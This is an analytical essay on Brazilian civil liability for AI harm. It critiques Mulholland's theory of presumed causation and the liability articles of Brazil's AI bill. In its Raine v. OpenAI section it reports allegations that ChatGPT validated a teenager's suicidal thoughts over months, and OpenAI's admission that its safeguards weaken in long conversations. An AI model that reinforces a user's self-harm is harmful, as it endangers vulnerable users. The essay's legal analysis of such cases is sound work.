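Mulholland uses two terms of her own. One is algorithmic harm (*dano algorítmico*), which is harm that arises from a system's autonomous operation rather than from a human decision that the system carries out. The system's optimisation rules, the patterns it learned from training data and the inferences it draws determine the result. The concept is close to the idea of full delegation in the 2019 chapter.

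Algorithmic causation (*causalidade algorítmica*) is the causal relation between the working of an algorithmic system and the harm it produces. She calls it a concept under construction. Instead of reconstructing the harmful event step by step, a court would consider:

- how likely it is, statistically, that a given configuration of the system produces a given category of harm
- how foreseeable the risk was when a business developed or operated the system
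- how much each business in the chain contributed to the result

Only the statistical criterion is about causation in the ordinary sense. Foreseeability usually matters to fault, and nobody can divide up contributions to a harm before deciding that the system contributed at all.

The statistical criterion works best for harm spread over many people. Mulholland's example is an automated credit system that keeps refusing loans to people of a particular ethnic origin. Any one refusal may have an innocent explanation, and the discrimination shows up only when someone compares thousands of them.

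### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and that the company neglected known risks, such as the chatbot's ability to simulate empathy. Their claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI expressed regret and acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long conversations.

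Mulholland uses Raine to ask in what sense a generative system's output can cause a human act such as suicide. No court has answered that question yet. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with 11 others, over the opposition of the boy's father, and stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and there was no sign of a ruling on the merits in Raine.

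A central dispute in California is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since OpenAI argues that it is a service and therefore outside product liability law. The distinction would matter much less in Brazil, where the Consumer Code imposes strict liability for both, so a Brazilian court would get to causation sooner. OpenAI could argue that the victim was exclusively to blame, but that defence fails if a defect in the chatbot also contributed to the harm.

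### The announcer's voice

The Brazilian case is an appeal that the São Paulo state court decided on 31 October 2024. A professional announcer claimed that a shopping centre's association of shopkeepers had used his voice without permission in an advertising campaign made with Microsoft Azure. The trial judge dismissed the claim, holding that proof that the voice was AI-generated was enough to clear the association. The appeal court annulled the judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It reasoned that generative systems work from databases of existing human expression, often gathered without consent, and that a business using a commercial AI tool still has a duty of care. Mulholland, the only source for the case here, reports no later decision.

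She says the ruling confirms her hypothesis empirically, because the judges had to build the standard of care themselves. One case can't confirm that much. The court used general law to correct a bad judgment, and Tepedino and Silva would have predicted that too, since they think ordinary liability law can usually cope.

The case also does not fit her definition of algorithmic harm well. People at the association, or working for it, chose to make an advertisement with a synthetic voice, so the software looks more like a tool they used than what determined the result.

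Her point about evidence is stronger. The announcer has almost no way to show that recordings of him were in the training data. An expert comparison can show that two voices are alike, but a synthetic voice may resemble someone whose recordings the developer never used. Resemblance may be enough to support a complaint that the public would take the voice for his, but not a complaint that someone copied his recordings.

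### How presumed causation works

Mulholland's proposed answer to such problems is the presumption of causation, the subject of her 2009 book. Where no specific rule applies, a judge may set aside the usual burden of proof and reason from common experience about what ordinarily happens. Mulholland combines this with a theory of risk-spreading, under which a business that creates an unreasonable risk should answer for its typical results. The reasoning would go like this:

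1. The victim proves the harm.
2. The victim proves that the defendant's activity created a risk of the harm that in fact occurred.
3. The court asks whether the activity is risky and whether harm of this kind is a characteristic result of it.
4. If so, the court treats the causal link as established, although nobody has shown how this particular harm came about.

The theory began with cases of alternative causation. Suppose two companies' delivery robots pass down the same street, one of them knocks over a pedestrian, and nobody can tell which. The presumption stops both companies from escaping liability by blaming each other.

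In Raine, by contrast, there is only one chatbot, and the doubt is whether its messages caused the harm. Presuming causation there is a much bigger step, because the defendant may have caused nothing. It might still be justified, particularly if the company holds all the evidence, but the robot example does not justify it. Mulholland also leaves open what a defendant could prove in reply. If a defendant could not avoid liability by proving that the harm would have happened anyway, the presumption would become a rule that makes businesses pay for the risks they create.

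### Whether probabilistic AI supports the presumption

Mulholland's most ambitious suggestion is a theory of "stochastic liability", based on a structural likeness ("homologia estrutural") she sees between generative AI and presumed causation. Generative AI is stochastic in that it produces output by sampling from probabilities. Presumed causation also relies on probability, and judges can use statistics to apply it rationally.

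I don't think this works, even if the presumption itself is sound.

A language model's probabilities concern which word should come next, whereas a court needs the probability that the harm would not have happened without the system's output. In Raine, the court can read what ChatGPT wrote, but no record shows what the boy would have done without those messages. That question would remain even if the chatbot always gave the same reply to the same message.

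The patient whom a triage system sent home shows what kind of figure would help. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, 10 get worse if they stay in hospital and 30 get worse if they go home. About 20 of those 30 would have been fine in hospital, so the chance that the decision harmed any one of them is roughly

(30 − 10) / 30 = 67%.

If only 15 get worse at home, the chance falls to (15 − 10) / 15, or 33%. Getting worse is a typical risk of being sent home too early in both versions, so the presumption would probably apply in both, even though the decision most likely made no difference in the second. The calculation doesn't use the software's own estimate of the patient's risk.

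Mulholland's comparison is still partly useful, because experts can run the same system thousands of times on the same input and count how often it gives a dangerous answer, which they cannot do with a human doctor. That count would be good evidence for applying the statistical criterion, if the company has kept the version the victim used. Experts would still need another source for the rate of harm without the system.

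She also overstates the break with older theories of causation. One, the equivalence of conditions, treats as a cause anything without which the harm would not have happened. Another, adequate causation, counts only conditions that ordinarily tend to produce such harm. Mulholland argues that both presuppose a deterministic chain of causes. But she derives the risk-spreading theory from adequate causation, which already involves a judgment about what usually happens.

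### The jurists' draft and the bill

A committee of jurists wrote the draft on which the bill was based. The version that Mulholland discusses, then before the Chamber of Deputies, treats liability quite differently:

| Question | Jurists' draft, arts. 27–29 | Bill, arts. 35–39 |
|---|---|---|
| High or excessive risk, outside consumer law | Strict liability | Civil Code and special laws; the court considers autonomy, degree of risk and the nature of the parties |
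| Lower risk, outside consumer law | Presumed fault, with the burden of proof reversed | The same general rule |
| Consumer cases | Consumer Code | Consumer Code |
| Several businesses | For high or excessive risk, each pays according to its part in the harm | General rules |
| Difficulty of proof | No separate rule discussed | The judge reverses the burden if the victim is at a disadvantage or the system makes proof too onerous |

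The two texts treat consumer cases the same way, so the choice between them would matter little to a family suing over a chatbot, but it would matter to the supplier ruined by a factory's purchasing system and probably to the announcer.

Mulholland's objections concern causation, the division of responsibility and prevention. She complains that the bill has no causation rule suited to AI. This seems only partly fair, because article 37 reverses the burden of proving the requirements of civil liability ("requisitos da responsabilidade civil"), which include the causal link. She praises the article but calls it incomplete because it does not define how much technical difficulty is enough to reverse the burden. She also describes reversal as only a possibility, but the text she quotes reads "o juiz inverterá", the judge *shall* reverse. The judge's discretion lies in deciding whether the conditions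 are met.

Mulholland does not discuss one limit of reversing the burden of proof. The shopkeepers' association has no more access to Microsoft's training data than the announcer does, so putting the burden on the association might win him the case but would not reveal the truth about his recordings.

On responsibility, Mulholland objects that general rules were not designed for a harm to which developers, model trainers, infrastructure suppliers, operators and users may all contribute. The draft at least recognised this problem by dividing liability according to each business's part in the harm.

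On prevention, Mulholland argues that the draft gave businesses a reason to assess risks, document decisions and take precautions, and that the bill removes it. The draft would have created two different incentives. Under presumed fault, good records would help a business show that it was careful. Under strict liability, those records would not free it from liability, and it would take precautions only because accidents cost it money. The bill still classifies systems by risk but drops the automatic connection between a system's class and the liability rule. This does make liability less predictable, since a company would not know before a lawsuit which rule applied to it.

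Mulholland suspects that the change serves businesses opposed to stricter liability, and refers to the theory of regulatory capture, but offers no direct evidence of their influence. Elsewhere she accepts that legislative caution makes the change understandable. Her comparison with the EU's AI Act also helps little, because the Act sorts systems by risk, as she points out, but does not establish who must compensate victims.

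Mulholland praises article 38 as well as article 37. Article 38 keeps participants liable when they test AI in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for experiments. Article 39 preserves liability rules in special laws, such as those on medical and environmental harm.

### Where the bill stands

The bill's wording could still change. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was unfinished and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

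No vote or new Chamber text had been reported by early December, so Articles 35 to 39 are best read as the version Mulholland criticised in May, not as settled law.

### Who bears the loss when a developer is insolvent

Suppose an AI system causes R$100,000 of harm outside a consumer relationship. A court attributes 60% of the harm to the developer and 40% to the operator. The developer is insolvent and pays nothing.

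| | Liability by share | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays the victim | R$40,000 | R$100,000 |
| Developer pays the victim | R$0 | R$0 |
| Victim's uncompensated loss | R$60,000 | R$0 |
| Operator's unpaid claim against the developer | R$0 | R$60,000 |

Article 942 of the Civil Code makes liability joint when the harm has more than one author. The victim can collect the full amount from either party, and whoever pays can then seek the other's share. This protects the victim better here. Even if the developer's creditors recovered 10% of their claims, a victim who could collect only each party's share would get just R$46,000.

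This is awkward for Mulholland, who wants full compensation but prefers the draft's phrase "na medida de sua participação no dano" ("according to their participation in the harm"). Read literally, the phrase gives the victim R$40,000. Shares must also be proved, which brings back the difficulty with opaque systems that she wants to solve.

The operator can also fairly complain that a small clinic responsible for 5% of the harm might have to pay for all of it because a software company became insolvent. But the clinic chose its supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the victim usually chose neither business. The best solution is probably to compensate the victim in full first, then use the shares only to divide the cost between the businesses. A legislature could say this expressly and keep the draft's risk classes. Under the bill, a victim relying on article 942 would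 still have to persuade the court that the developer and operator both caused the same harm.

### Changes since 2019

Mulholland still wants the businesses behind autonomous systems to pay for the harm, and still thinks fault is a poor basis for holding them liable. Her ground for liability has changed most. She relied on development risk in the passage on page 335, but relies on causation and risk classes in the 2026 article. She also no longer lists possible legal statuses for AI, and assumes that some person or company will pay.

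Autonomy defined the subject of Mulholland's 2019 chapter, and it is still part of the definition of algorithmic harm. Yet the jurists' draft, which she prefers, required compensation whatever the system's degree of autonomy and let the type of liability depend on risk. The bill she criticises, by contrast, requires courts to consider autonomy. The draft's approach is better, since a fully autonomous film recommender is less dangerous than a surgical robot that a doctor supervises.

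The foreseeability criterion is harder to reconcile with the chapter. If nobody could have discovered a danger when the system went on sale, the criterion would count against a causal link, and the victim could lose in a situation where development risk was supposed to make the business liable. Mulholland could avoid the conflict by using foreseeability only to divide the cost among businesses, or by asking whether the general type of danger was foreseeable instead of the particular accident.
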